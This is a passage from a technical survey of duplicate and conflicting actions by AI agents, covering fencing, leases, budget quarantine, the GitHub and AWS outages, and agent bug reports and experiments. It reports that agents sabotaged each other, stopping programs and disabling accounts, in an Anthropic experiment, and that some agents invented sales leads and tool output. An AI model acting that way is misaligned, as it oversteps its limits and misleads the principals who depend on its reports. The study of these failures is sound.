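In the third test, two candidates competed to replace the same agent. Five yes-or-no choices about the order of commands gave 32 schedules. In each schedule, only one candidate won and the gateway refused the old agent. The commands ran one at a time, so the test did not cover simultaneous requests.

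Tests like these can reveal mistakes in the program and show that it follows the design in the cases tried. The proof covers every sequence of events, but only if its assumptions hold. Neither indicates how often a deployed system would meet those assumptions.

### Budgets when the outcome is unknown

In the succession model, money counts as spent once the gateway accepts a payment. But an orchestrator may not know whether a silent agent's payment was accepted. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how guessing whether it was can lead to overspending, even when the orchestrator divided the budget correctly.

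In their example, a principal authorises two paid actions, and a coordinator gives one to each of two workers. The second worker carries out its action. The first sends a payment request but gets no reply, so its controller declares it dead and returns its unspent action to the coordinator. The second worker uses that action as well, and then the first worker's payment goes through, making three paid actions when the principal authorised only two.

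A longer timeout would not solve this, because silence does not show whether the payment happened. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money out of use until there is evidence of the outcome. At every moment, the budget satisfies

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

"In transit" means that one agent has given up the money and another has not yet received it. "Quarantined" means that a request may have reached the gateway but its outcome is unknown.

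1. The system reserves the most the action could cost and saves a record of the request with a fixed idempotency key.
2. It moves the money into quarantine, and only then sends the request.
3. If the gateway returns a signed receipt, the system records the actual cost as spent and releases any remainder.
4. If no reply arrives, the money stays in quarantine while a recovery program asks the gateway about that request.
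5. If the gateway never accepted the request, it raises its minimum fencing token so that it can never accept it later. It then certifies that the action did not happen, and the system releases the money.
6. If nobody can obtain a receipt or a certificate, the money stays in quarantine or an administrator writes it off.

Step 5 raises the minimum token before the gateway reports whether it has a record of the payment, so a payment with no record can't go through later with the old token. In the opposite order, the gateway could report no record and then accept the request a moment later.

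The gateway may have accepted the first refund agent's $400 request before the token changed, so the new token does not by itself show that the earlier payment failed. Zhu and Wang therefore state that an epoch is never evidence that the previous effect did not happen. The second agent must not treat the $400 as unspent until the gateway certifies that the payment did not happen.

The drawback of this rule is lost liveness. If the program crashes after moving the money into quarantine but before sending the request, the money is unavailable even though no payment was made. If the payment provider cannot confirm the outcome, the money may remain unavailable permanently.

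Network faults cause a similar problem with money that no agent has tried to spend yet. If two agents lose contact with each other and both see that one unit remains, both can spend it. Giving each agent its own share in advance lets both keep spending during the fault, but an agent that uses up its share must wait even if the other has money left.

The budget rule limits total spending but does not prevent repetition, so the firm still needs either an idempotency key that both agents use or a permission that only one of them can hold.

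### Refusing every token except the current one

Ordinary fencing refuses a token lower than the highest one the service has seen. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a stricter rule. If request q carries epoch e(q) and the current epoch is E, then

e(q) ≠ E means that the gateway refuses q.

His epoch rises whenever the agent's authority changes, even if the agent stays the same. In his example, a trading agent gets authorisation for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which raises the epoch to 42. The gateway refuses the order when it arrives, and the agent must apply for a new authorisation under the lower limit.

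This works only if the gateway has the current epoch. If its copy still shows 41, the gateway will accept the outdated order and refuse a valid one marked 42. The improvement over ordinary fencing therefore comes mainly from consulting an up-to-date record, not from replacing "lower than" with "different from". Shajari notes that a recently saved copy is not enough for strict enforcement. If the gateway cannot confirm the current epoch, it must refuse the action or obtain a new authorisation, so losing contact with the record can stop valid work.

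The prototype keeps a single epoch for all of an agent's authority, so lowering the agent's trading limit also invalidates unrelated queued actions. Shajari tested the rule with a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The test is evidence that the gateway refuses outdated orders, but it does not cover orders that a real broker has received and not yet carried out.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

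A service that has lost contact with the central record can still refuse an agent whose credentials have expired. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 helpers, each with an access token valid for an hour. After the operator shuts down the main agent, the helpers can continue to change and deploy code until their tokens expire.

In Deochake's scheme, the delegating agent regularly signs a short message, called a *heartbeat*, and sends it to its helpers. A helper must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the signature with a public key it saved earlier and checks the heartbeat's age with its own clock. Once the delegating agent stops sending heartbeats, the last one soon becomes too old and the helpers lose access, even if no shutdown message reaches them.

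Let F be the maximum age the service accepts, h the interval between heartbeats and d the allowance for clock error. The helpers can continue for at most

F + h + d.

With the recommended interval of 10 seconds, Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds, compared with an hour for an ordinary token. In tests with 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy, access ended within the calculated limit. The guarantee requires synchronised clocks and a signing key that nobody can steal. Anyone with the key could keep producing heartbeats, and the services would then need a message telling them to reject the key.

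Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay in revoking access permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls at 100 calls a second. At that rate, even a 40-second delay would allow about 4,000, and a single call is enough to issue a duplicate refund.

Heartbeats also do not settle which of two helpers is in charge, so expiring credentials suit a complete shutdown better than a handover. If an orchestrator replaces one helper and keeps running, its heartbeats remain valid for both the old helper and the new one, and revoking the old helper takes a separate mechanism. If the firm replaces an orchestrator that has gone silent, the old orchestrator may still be running and sending heartbeats to its helpers.

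### The gateway assumption

Both papers by Zhu and Wang assume that every consequential action passes through a gateway, and Shajari's guarantee depends on the same condition. Deochake moves the check to the services, but each service must still require a valid heartbeat.

The assumption easily fails for the bookkeeper who gives the same invoices to two separate tools. The accounting assistant might pay through a gateway while the general-purpose agent uses its own access to the bank account. The gateway's ledger would show one set of payments, all within budget, but the bank would pay each invoice twice. The proofs, though correct, would not apply to this firm. A coding agent with a command line and saved passwords raises the same problem, because any program it runs may offer another route to the service.

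Besides receiving every request, the gateway must correctly identify what each one does. One agent might refund $400 to a customer's card while another issues $400 of store credit. If the gateway treats these as unrelated permissions, the customer can be compensated twice for the same complaint. Zhu and Wang assume in the succession model that the system correctly translates each request into its real effect. For a refund, someone must decide in advance which kinds of compensation count as the same thing.

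Shajari's rule also needs a gateway that checks an action at the point where it takes effect, which an outside bank or broker may not offer.

If the bank does not reply to a payment request, the gateway, like the agent it was meant to control, cannot tell whether the payment went through. Zhu and Wang distinguish services by how much they help in this situation. Their full guarantee needs a service that refuses old tokens, recognises repeated requests and can report what happened to each one. If a service issues receipts but cannot recognise repeats, the system must keep the money in quarantine after an unclear result, perhaps forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can keep its own figures consistent but cannot guarantee that they match what the bank paid.

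## Split-brain incidents in computing infrastructure

Incident reports show which of a design's assumptions fail in running systems and what happens next. They cannot show how often such failures occur, because companies usually publish reports only after large outages and seldom say how many handovers succeeded. GitHub's report on an October 2018 fault and AWS's report on an October 2025 fault are detailed enough to follow events almost minute by minute.

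### GitHub, October 2018

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps most of its records other than code in clusters of MySQL databases. In each cluster, one server (the *primary*) accepts changes and the others copy them. A database management program called Orchestrator replaces primaries that fail. Copies of Orchestrator run at several sites and elect a leader using the Raft consensus protocol, so a site that loses contact with the others cannot order a replacement.

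The primaries were in a data centre on the US East Coast. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives the following timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | Maintenance on optical equipment cut the data centre's link to GitHub's East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. Orchestrator's copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud formed a majority and began making West Coast servers the new primaries. |
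| 22:54 | Alarms began. |
| 23:02 | Engineers found many database clusters in an unexpected arrangement, with only West Coast servers listed. |
| 23:07 | They blocked further software releases. |
| 23:19 | They paused website builds and webhooks (automatic messages to other companies' systems) to protect users' data. |
| 22 October, 00:05 | They began planning to restore the East Coast databases from backups. |
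| 06:51 | Several clusters had finished restoring. |
| 11:12 | All primaries were back on the East Coast, but dozens of read-only copies were hours out of date. |
| 16:24 | The copies had caught up. |
| 23:03 | GitHub finished the backlog and declared the incident over, 24 hours and 11 minutes after it began. |

The election worked, and Orchestrator's East Coast leader stepped down when it lost its majority, as Raft requires. But the East Coast databases were not part of that election, and nothing stopped them from accepting writes, so applications in the same data centre kept writing to them during the break. When the link returned, the applications switched to the West Coast, and each side held changes that the other lacked. One of the busiest clusters had 954 writes that existed only in the East, while the West then accepted more than 30 minutes of new ones.

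GitHub knew about this weakness. Four months earlier, GitHub (2018) had described how applications in an isolated data centre could still write to the old primary there. It was building a mechanism to shut down the old primary from inside the isolated site, but warned that even this would allow a short split brain. *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind*, a later post by GitHub's database team about a repair tool, confirms that the team expected the split but not the need to move back. Applications on the East Coast ran too slowly when most database calls had to cross the country, but the old primaries could not simply start copying from the new ones, partly because both sides had used the same automatic record numbers for different records.

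GitHub reported that it lost no user data, although it was still reconciling a few seconds of writes by hand when it published its analysis. Some users had already repeated their missing changes, so restoring the originals automatically could have created duplicates. GitHub also dropped about 200,000 webhook messages that had waited in the queue past a time limit.

A fencing token checked by the databases would probably not have prevented the split, because the East Coast primaries had lost contact with the majority and could not have received a higher token until the link returned. A lease would have worked better. If each primary had held a 60-second lease, renewed every ten seconds, and Orchestrator had waited for the lease to expire before appointing a successor, at least 50 seconds would have remained on the lease when the link failed. The link would have returned before any takeover.

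During a longer break, however, the old primary could accept writes under a valid lease and then lose contact before copying them. The only complete protection is to confirm a write only after another site has stored it, which slows every write and can stop writes during a fault. GitHub's primaries waited at most half a second for a copy, and only for one in their own data centre. After the incident, GitHub chose to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions.

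### Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025

Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps these addresses up to date. A component called the Planner writes successive plans for distributing traffic. Three identical workers, called Enactors, apply the plans to Route 53, AWS's DNS service. The Enactors run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

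All three Enactors had authority to act, and they took turns using a lock. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript published by Kazuya, records the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard's explanation of how it worked. The lock is a DNS record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes first deletes this record, specifying its exact expected contents, and then recreates it. If another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch. The check and the change therefore happen in one indivisible step, as fencing requires.

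The failure happened even though this lock worked. Howard illustrated it with invented plan numbers.

1. One Enactor picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the installed plan.
2. It fails several times in a row to get the lock for DynamoDB's main address in the region, and waits after each attempt.
3. The other Enactors install newer plans, up to plan 145.
4. The delayed Enactor gets the lock and installs plan 110 over plan 145. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
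5. The Enactor that installed plan 145 runs a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145. These include plan 110, which is now in use.
6. DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address, so new connections fail.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The team received hundreds of alarms, one of which pointed directly to the cause, but finding it took 15 minutes. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the outage to DNS, and at 1:15 a.m. temporary measures reconnected some internal services. Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as outdated records expired.

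Another safety feature prevented the Enactors from repairing the fault themselves. Every update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could return to it. That plan had been deleted, so each new update failed.

The outage also disrupted EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, which uses leases to keep track of its physical servers and needs DynamoDB to renew them. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines from 4:14 a.m., and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. But a backlog of network changes and other faults followed, and AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it started. It finished repairing the last affected clusters of Redshift, its data-analysis service, early the next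 morning. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide, and by 28 October it had installed a fix and turned the automation back on in every region.

An ordinary fencing token would not have prevented this incident either, because the delayed Enactor had acquired the lock most recently and would have carried the highest token. But its plan was outdated, like the withdrawn $400 refund instruction. Route 53 would have had to reject any plan older than the installed one, with the check and the update done in a single step. Operators who need to restore an old plan could give it a new number, as Zhu and Wang do when they return an agent to earlier code. The clean-up also needed to check that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

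*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a small formal model. A model checker found no fault when each Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. When these were three separate steps, the checker found a sequence in which one Enactor deletes the plan that another has just installed.

AWS built its own model after the outage. According to Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), the model showed that later changes to the original design had introduced the fault. A proof of the original design would therefore have been correct but would not have prevented the outage.

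The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticised AWS's written report for omitting why one Enactor was slow and whether the same thing had happened before. Howard's talk explained the delay. Knowing whether it had happened before would help to show whether the outage followed a single unlucky sequence or a series of harmless near misses.

### A study of 136 failures

In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) looked for patterns in 136 failures caused by *network partitions*, faults that prevent some machines from communicating with others. The failures occurred in 25 widely used systems, including databases, message queues and job schedulers. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, an organisation that tests distributed systems. They found the other 32 by deliberately breaking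 network connections in seven of the systems.

About 80% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they broke one of the system's guarantees or crashed it. (The study's counts for individual systems give a slightly lower figure, 104 of 136, or 76%.) In 90% of cases the client received no error or warning, and 21% left damage that remained after the network recovered.

Leader election played a part in about 40% of the failures, or 54 cases. In about 31 of these, an old leader and its successor were active at the same time. In about ten of the 54, a server voted for two candidates, which correct majority voting forbids. Having a sound algorithm available was not enough to prevent these failures, since 15 of the 25 systems used majority voting.

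Changes to a cluster's membership contributed to another fifth of the failures. GitHub later had an incident of this kind when, during a routine upgrade, it added machines too quickly to a cluster running ZooKeeper, a coordination service (GitHub, 2020). The new machines elected a second leader and in effect formed a second cluster. The resulting disruption lasted two and a half hours.

One failure in the study closely resembles the original refund example. In Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large amounts of data, a manager assigns each job to a coordinating program. If the manager loses contact with that program, it assumes the program has failed and starts another. But the first program can still reach the machines doing the work, so it finishes the job and sends the client a result. The second program then runs the job again and sends a second result. Alquraan and colleagues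 found that several other systems also assume an unreachable machine has stopped.

They also found that 64% of the failures needed either no client activity during the partition or activity on only one side, so preventing clients from using both sides is not enough. In the MapReduce case, the client does nothing after submitting the job.

These percentages describe known serious failures, not the chance that a partition will cause one. The study drew on bug tracker searches for terms such as "split-brain", and excluded tickets marked minor and failures that an ordinary crash could also cause. It is therefore good evidence about which mechanisms break, but estimates of a typical network fault's severity based on it would probably be too high.

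### Tests of etcd's locks

Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) tested etcd, the coordination store that Kubernetes uses, on clusters of five machines. The tests paused and crashed processes, interrupted the network and changed the clocks. The database at etcd's core behaved correctly throughout, but its locks did not. With leases of one to three seconds, two processes could generally hold the same lock at once after only a few minutes, even without these faults.

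In a more practical test, five processes used an etcd lock to take turns updating a set of numbers stored outside etcd. Each process acquired the lock, read the set, waited about a second and wrote the set back with one number added. The leases lasted two seconds, and the testers paused processes every five seconds. About 18% of the updates recorded as successful were lost because another process overwrote them.

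Jepsen traced part of the problem to a bug. A process could wait for the lock, lose its lease while waiting, and still receive a message that it now held the lock. The etcd team fixed the bug, but the fix cannot protect a process that pauses after receiving the lock.

Another test stored the set inside etcd and made each write conditional on the process still holding its lock. No updates disappeared. The comparison supports checking authority where a change takes effect, but it covers only changes made in a single write. A process that needs several writes could still lose the lock partway through and leave the job unfinished.

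The 18% figure comes from very short leases and very frequent pauses, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. etcd's developers accepted the main point and replied that the lock guarantees exclusion only for data inside etcd and gives weaker protection to anything outside it.

### Lessons for AI agents

The DynamoDB failure is the most relevant to AI agents. The Enactor fell far behind only after an unlikely series of setbacks, but a language-model agent can routinely fall behind because it reasons slowly. Suppose two agents take turns updating a shop's prices. One reads the current prices, works out a discount and waits for the other to finish. When its turn comes, it has exclusive authority, but its figures may be out of date. The shop's system would have to check that the prices had not changed since the agent read them.

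EC2's trouble with leases could also recur in agent systems. If the database that stores agents' leases fails for an hour, every lease may expire, even if the agents are healthy. An orchestrator that responds by replacing all the agents at once could overload the system just as it recovers, while the original agents are still working.

Repairs may be harder after a split-brain between agents than they were for GitHub. GitHub's gh-mysql-rewind finds the changes that only the old primary received and reverses them, starting with the most recent. This works because the database log records each row before and after a change. A firm could use a similar log to undo an agent's edits to the firm's records, but not to recall an email the agent had sent.

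AWS's use of identical workers does not carry over to language-model agents. Howard explained that two Enactors can safely do the same work at the same time because applying a plan twice gives the same result as applying it once. Two language-model agents with the same mandate may choose different actions, and even identical actions can do harm if both agents send the same payment.

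## Reports of duplicate and conflicting work by deployed AI agents

Much of the evidence about duplicate actions by AI agents comes from users' bug reports. For their ACRFence paper of March 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected reports about 12 frameworks and tools for building or running agents. The counts in their table total at least 45 issues with the side effects of *tool calls*, the requests through which an agent acts on other software. None of the 12 ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. A maintainer of one of them, LangGraph, confirmed that it can rerun a step when a paused workflow resumes, and acknowledged that this was hard to fix.

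The table cites one source for each framework. Some of these sources describe duplicate actions, but others concern something else.

| Framework | Issues counted | Problem listed in the survey | Subject of the cited source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice and resends emails. | A bug that makes the group run twice at every call |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval. | A bug that makes the agent call tools twice once the user gives permission |
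| Cursor | 4 | Undo reverts the work of unrelated agents. | A complaint that undoing one agent's work affects other agents |
| n8n | 3 | A retry causes repeated charges. | Advice on preventing duplicate charges |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 | The agent repeats function calls. | An error message about a duplicate identifier |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice. | Duplicate requests to the language model, which double its cost |

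The survey is good evidence that repeated tool calls affect frameworks built by many teams, but 45 is not a count of duplicate actions. LiveKit's duplicate requests waste money but may not change anything outside the agent, and the Cursor complaint describes a conflict.

Bug reports are also a biased sample. A user who receives the same email twice will notice, but a duplicate database entry may go unnoticed for months. Popular frameworks attract more reports than obscure ones, even if both fail equally often, and the reports don't show how many runs went well. The counts therefore can't be used to rank the frameworks by reliability or to estimate how often their agents repeat an action.

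### Why a restored agent pays again

Zheng and colleagues also tested the problem directly by connecting the coding tool Claude Code, running on the language model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank. The bank could recognise a repeated transfer by its reference number. In each of 10 trials, the agent made a transfer, returned to a checkpoint from just before it and paid again. In 10 trials without a return to a checkpoint, it never paid twice.

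As in the earlier $500 example, the restored agent wrote a new random reference number, so the bank did not recognise the repeat. Such numbers almost never repeat, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The comparison shows that the second payment resulted from the restore rather than from a general tendency of the model to pay twice. It does not show how often, in ordinary use, agents return to a checkpoint after completing a payment.

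Zheng and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause or misuse restores to repeat payments or reuse old approvals.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and outside services and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with this record, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the agent tried to repeat the $500 transfer, ACRFence would return the bank's original reply without paying again. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work.

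Zheng and colleagues did not implement the remedy, and they note that the second model could misjudge a request. Khan later used the same general approach in a software layer called REMIT. ACRFence's comparison would run only after a restore, so it would not help if an orchestrator replaced a refund agent that had stopped responding with a new one. An idempotency key from the orchestrator would cover both cases if the bank accepts such keys.

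### Two agents sharing a folder

*Seven parallel-wake races in a shared-checkout multi-agent system*, a post from Dutch AI Agents, describes collisions between two agents in May 2026. The agents worked from the same folder, sometimes started within seconds of each other, and had no orchestrator to divide the work. One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the post.

In the most serious case, both agents replied to the same prospective customer within seconds. The second agent had checked their shared Git history and found no reply, because the first agent had sent its message but not yet recorded it there. According to the post, this delay usually lasted 5 to 30 seconds.

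Other collisions had similar causes. One agent overwrote a web page while the other was editing it, because the unfinished edits were on disk but not in Git's history. When the operator sent a message to both agents, each tried to open the same online shop account, and they stored two different passwords for it.

After most collisions, the agents added another check, such as reading the log of sent messages or looking for unfinished edits. These checks make collisions less likely, but two agents can still collide if both check before either acts. The post proposes a lock on each recipient's address that would expire after two minutes. This would prevent that overlap if every message had to pass through the lock, but an agent that paused for more than two minutes between taking the lock and sending could still cause a duplicate.

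In the seventh incident, the duplicate existed only in the log. Both agents tried to post the same reply on a social network, which accepted one and silently rejected the other. The posting tool recorded a reply as posted once the text box emptied, so it logged two replies. Counts based on agents' own logs can therefore be too high as well as too low.

The account is useful for understanding how the collisions happened, but less reliable on how often they did. It reports seven incidents in four days, although the times it gives span only about a day and a half. A companion post describes agents in the same project inventing sales leads and tool output.

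Some security managers expect similar collisions on a larger scale. In an interview for *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), James Robinson, head of security at Netskope, asked what would happen if six agents responded to one incident. If an employee reported a suspicious email, for example, all six might contact the same person. Robinson was making a forecast and did not describe a case in which this had happened.

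Robinson suggested borrowing collision detection from early Ethernet networks, in which machines that transmitted at the same time detected the collision, waited and tried again. A machine can safely resend a garbled network message, but the method works less well for an email to a customer, who may already have both copies by the time the agents detect the collision. He also suggested letting agents see whether another agent had claimed an incident, which would help only if they checked before acting.

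### Large teams of coding agents

Builders of larger agent teams report that task locks often failed to prevent duplicate work. In Carlini's compiler project, all 16 agents ended up working on the same Linux kernel bug even though they used text files to lock tasks.

Carlini's solution, described in February 2026, was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the program could narrow it down further. Agents with different selections could then fix different bugs. Some pairs of files failed only together, so Carlini needed another technique to find them.

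The agents' edits still conflicted often, but Carlini reports that the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment from January 2026 at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, and each was supposed to lock the file before changing it. But the agents kept locks too long or never released them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without acquiring one. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

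Lin adds in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more detailed prompts did not fix the locking. A lease could have released failed agents' locks automatically, but an agent could also have lost its lease while still working. To stop agents from changing the file without a lock, the software controlling the file would have had to reject those changes. Both measures use software to manage the locks, which seems safer than relying on the language model to follow the procedure.

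Cursor next let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Cursor then introduced planners, which divide a project into tasks, and workers, which each complete one task in their own copy of the code. The team also tried an agent that checked and combined all the work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

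The final design still allows some overlap. When Cursor required error-free code before every saved change, many agents tried to fix the same error and interfered with each other. Cursor therefore accepted a small number of errors and recommended a clean-up before release. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour. Tolerating errors suits code that someone can correct before release, but it does not suit payments, because a firm cannot send duplicates and correct them afterwards.

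These accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools involved, and they describe projects the companies considered successful. A company has less reason to write about a project its agents ruined. But the companies had little reason to invent the failures they admitted, so their descriptions of what went wrong are probably more reliable than their claims about how well the final designs worked. Lin, for example, reports minimal conflicts among hundreds of workers but doesn't give the number of conflicts.

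### Anthropic's experiments with up to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared several models on the same project. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared an online forum and a code repository. To contribute code, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

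In teams of 80, agents using the older model Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those using Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged into the main version. Anthropic reports that the pull requests often conflicted with one another and that the agents then abandoned them. The low merge rate shows poor coordination, but it does not measure how many pull requests conflicted, and Anthropic does not give that number.

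Newer models merged most of their proposals, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its work. A low conflict rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they barely work together. Telling the agents to adopt roles, or to take orders from one agent acting as chief executive, made little difference.

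Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two copies of a model with the same mandate may therefore be quite likely to choose the same action. But the agent in Zheng and colleagues' test wrote a new reference number for every payment, so two agents can issue the same refund under different reference numbers, and the bank can miss the duplication.

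Similar behaviour can also overload a shared service. In a test with a limited job queue, agents wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. An orchestrator or gateway that serves many agents would need to limit each agent's requests so that requests for one mandate could not block those for others.

Overlapping work was easier to manage in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions and a shared forum, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Agents using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way. Two agents that found the same flaw would have wasted computing time, but the separate agent could reject the second report so that the flaw was counted only once.

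The most serious conflicts arose when agents had incompatible instructions. In an experiment based on behaviour it had observed in real use, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other, for example by stopping each other's programs and disabling accounts.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced out the others or did not end. The agents were carrying out three separate mandates, so their actions conflicted rather than duplicated each other.

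A principal could cause the same conflict by replacing a mandate without stopping the agent that held the old one. Newer models were more likely to reach a truce, but this could still mean abandoning the principal's current instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents had enough control over the shared machine to revoke the others' access. An orchestrator should therefore prevent the agents from changing the records and permissions that determine which of them is in charge.

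### Pull requests on GitHub

Researchers can calculate rates of duplicate work in public code repositories because they can count every pull request that agents have opened there. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub, about 71% of which were merged. They examined 600 of those that failed and classed 142, or nearly 24%, as duplicates of another pull request.

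The other pull request may have come from a person, so agents did not necessarily repeat each other's work in a quarter of cases. In one example, a maintainer closed a proposal because a newer one combined several changes. The sample also left out successful pull requests, so the share among all pull requests is probably much lower. However, 228 of the 600 had received no meaningful human review, and some of these may have been duplicates that nobody noticed.

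*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studies overlap in the same collection. In 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories, at least two pull requests from agents were open at the same time. In more than 99% of overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex. This measure overstates how often agents work simultaneously, because a pull request can stay open for weeks after an agent finishes it.

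Xu and colleagues then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes. They could test 716 pairs. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In about 15% of the conflicting files, both pull requests had created the same file with different contents, which may indicate duplicated work. In another 27%, one pull request had deleted the file and the other had changed it.

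The difference between products does not prove that mixing them causes more conflicts. Only 122 repositories had overlapping pull requests from different products, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Git detects only textual clashes and would miss one like the renamed function that Yang and colleagues describe, so the true share of incompatible pairs is probably higher.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), a much larger study, tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the version of the code they were meant to change and found that 27.67% conflicted with it. Xu and colleagues cite this as the rate for all agent pull requests, but Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged ones. The overall rate may well be lower, since a conflict is one reason a pull request doesn't get merged. The conflicting changes may also have come from people rather than other agents.

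Smaller pull requests conflicted less often. The conflict rate was 9.9% for those that changed about two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. Dividing a mandate into small tasks may therefore reduce conflicts, although larger changes may also involve harder tasks or take longer to finish.

Pull requests make duplicate work less harmful because a reviewer can compare two proposals and merge only one. An agent with direct access to a bank account has no such review step, so conflict rates from GitHub cannot be used to estimate conflict rates for payments.

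### The MAST audit

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), examined *traces*, step-by-step records of agents at work, from seven multi-agent frameworks. The researchers used 150 traces to develop a classification of failures called MAST, then applied it to more than 1,600 traces with the help of a language model. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups, including misalignment between agents. The study does not show how often agents duplicate actions.

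Yang and colleagues list this MAST group, with a figure of 36.9%, in a table of failures they attribute to concurrency. They give its causes as outdated reads and inconsistent data. But the group also covers agents that fail to ask for clarification or ignore information from others, and these failures can happen when only one agent acts at a time.

The 36.9% is also a share of the failures found, not of all tasks or actions, so it could stay the same even if agents failed less often. Calculating a rate of duplicate actions would require dividing the number of intended effects that agents carried out more than once by the number they were supposed to carry out. The MAST figures include neither number, and they cover frameworks and models from 2025 or earlier.

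## Experiments on duplicate actions after an unclear result

Unlike bug reports, experiments can measure how often agents duplicate actions, because the researchers set the task, cause the fault and record every effect. Li did this in September 2026 with LIMBO, a set of simulated services for testing what agents do when they cannot tell whether an action took effect.

### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO's six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployment. An agent gets a routine job, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. The instructions end with a request that every action happen exactly once. The test software then causes a fault at one chosen action. The twelve kinds of fault include timeouts, misleading error messages and batches that stop halfway. The agent can look up records, wait on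 a simulated clock or ask a simulated on-call operator for help.

Each service records what it did in a ledger that the agent cannot see, and the grading relies on this ledger instead of the agent's own report. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs. In some runs, an established program such as GitHub Copilot CLI replaced the basic program around the model, but this made almost no difference.

Three of the faults matter most for duplicates. Suppose an agent asks a bank to send a customer a $400 refund.

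- *Lost acknowledgement.* The bank pays, but its reply never arrives and the agent gets a timeout. If the agent checks the list of payments, it finds the refund and can stop.
- *Late commit.* The agent gets the same timeout, but its request is still in flight. It checks the list, finds nothing and sends the refund again. A minute later the first request takes effect too, so the customer receives $800.
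- *Redelivery.* The network delivers the request twice and the bank pays twice. The agent gets an ordinary success message.

The table shows the share of runs in which an agent duplicated an effect. Li classed six of the models as frontier and two as weaker. The ninth model completed only part of the test, so the combined figures exclude it.

| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
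| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error although the action succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

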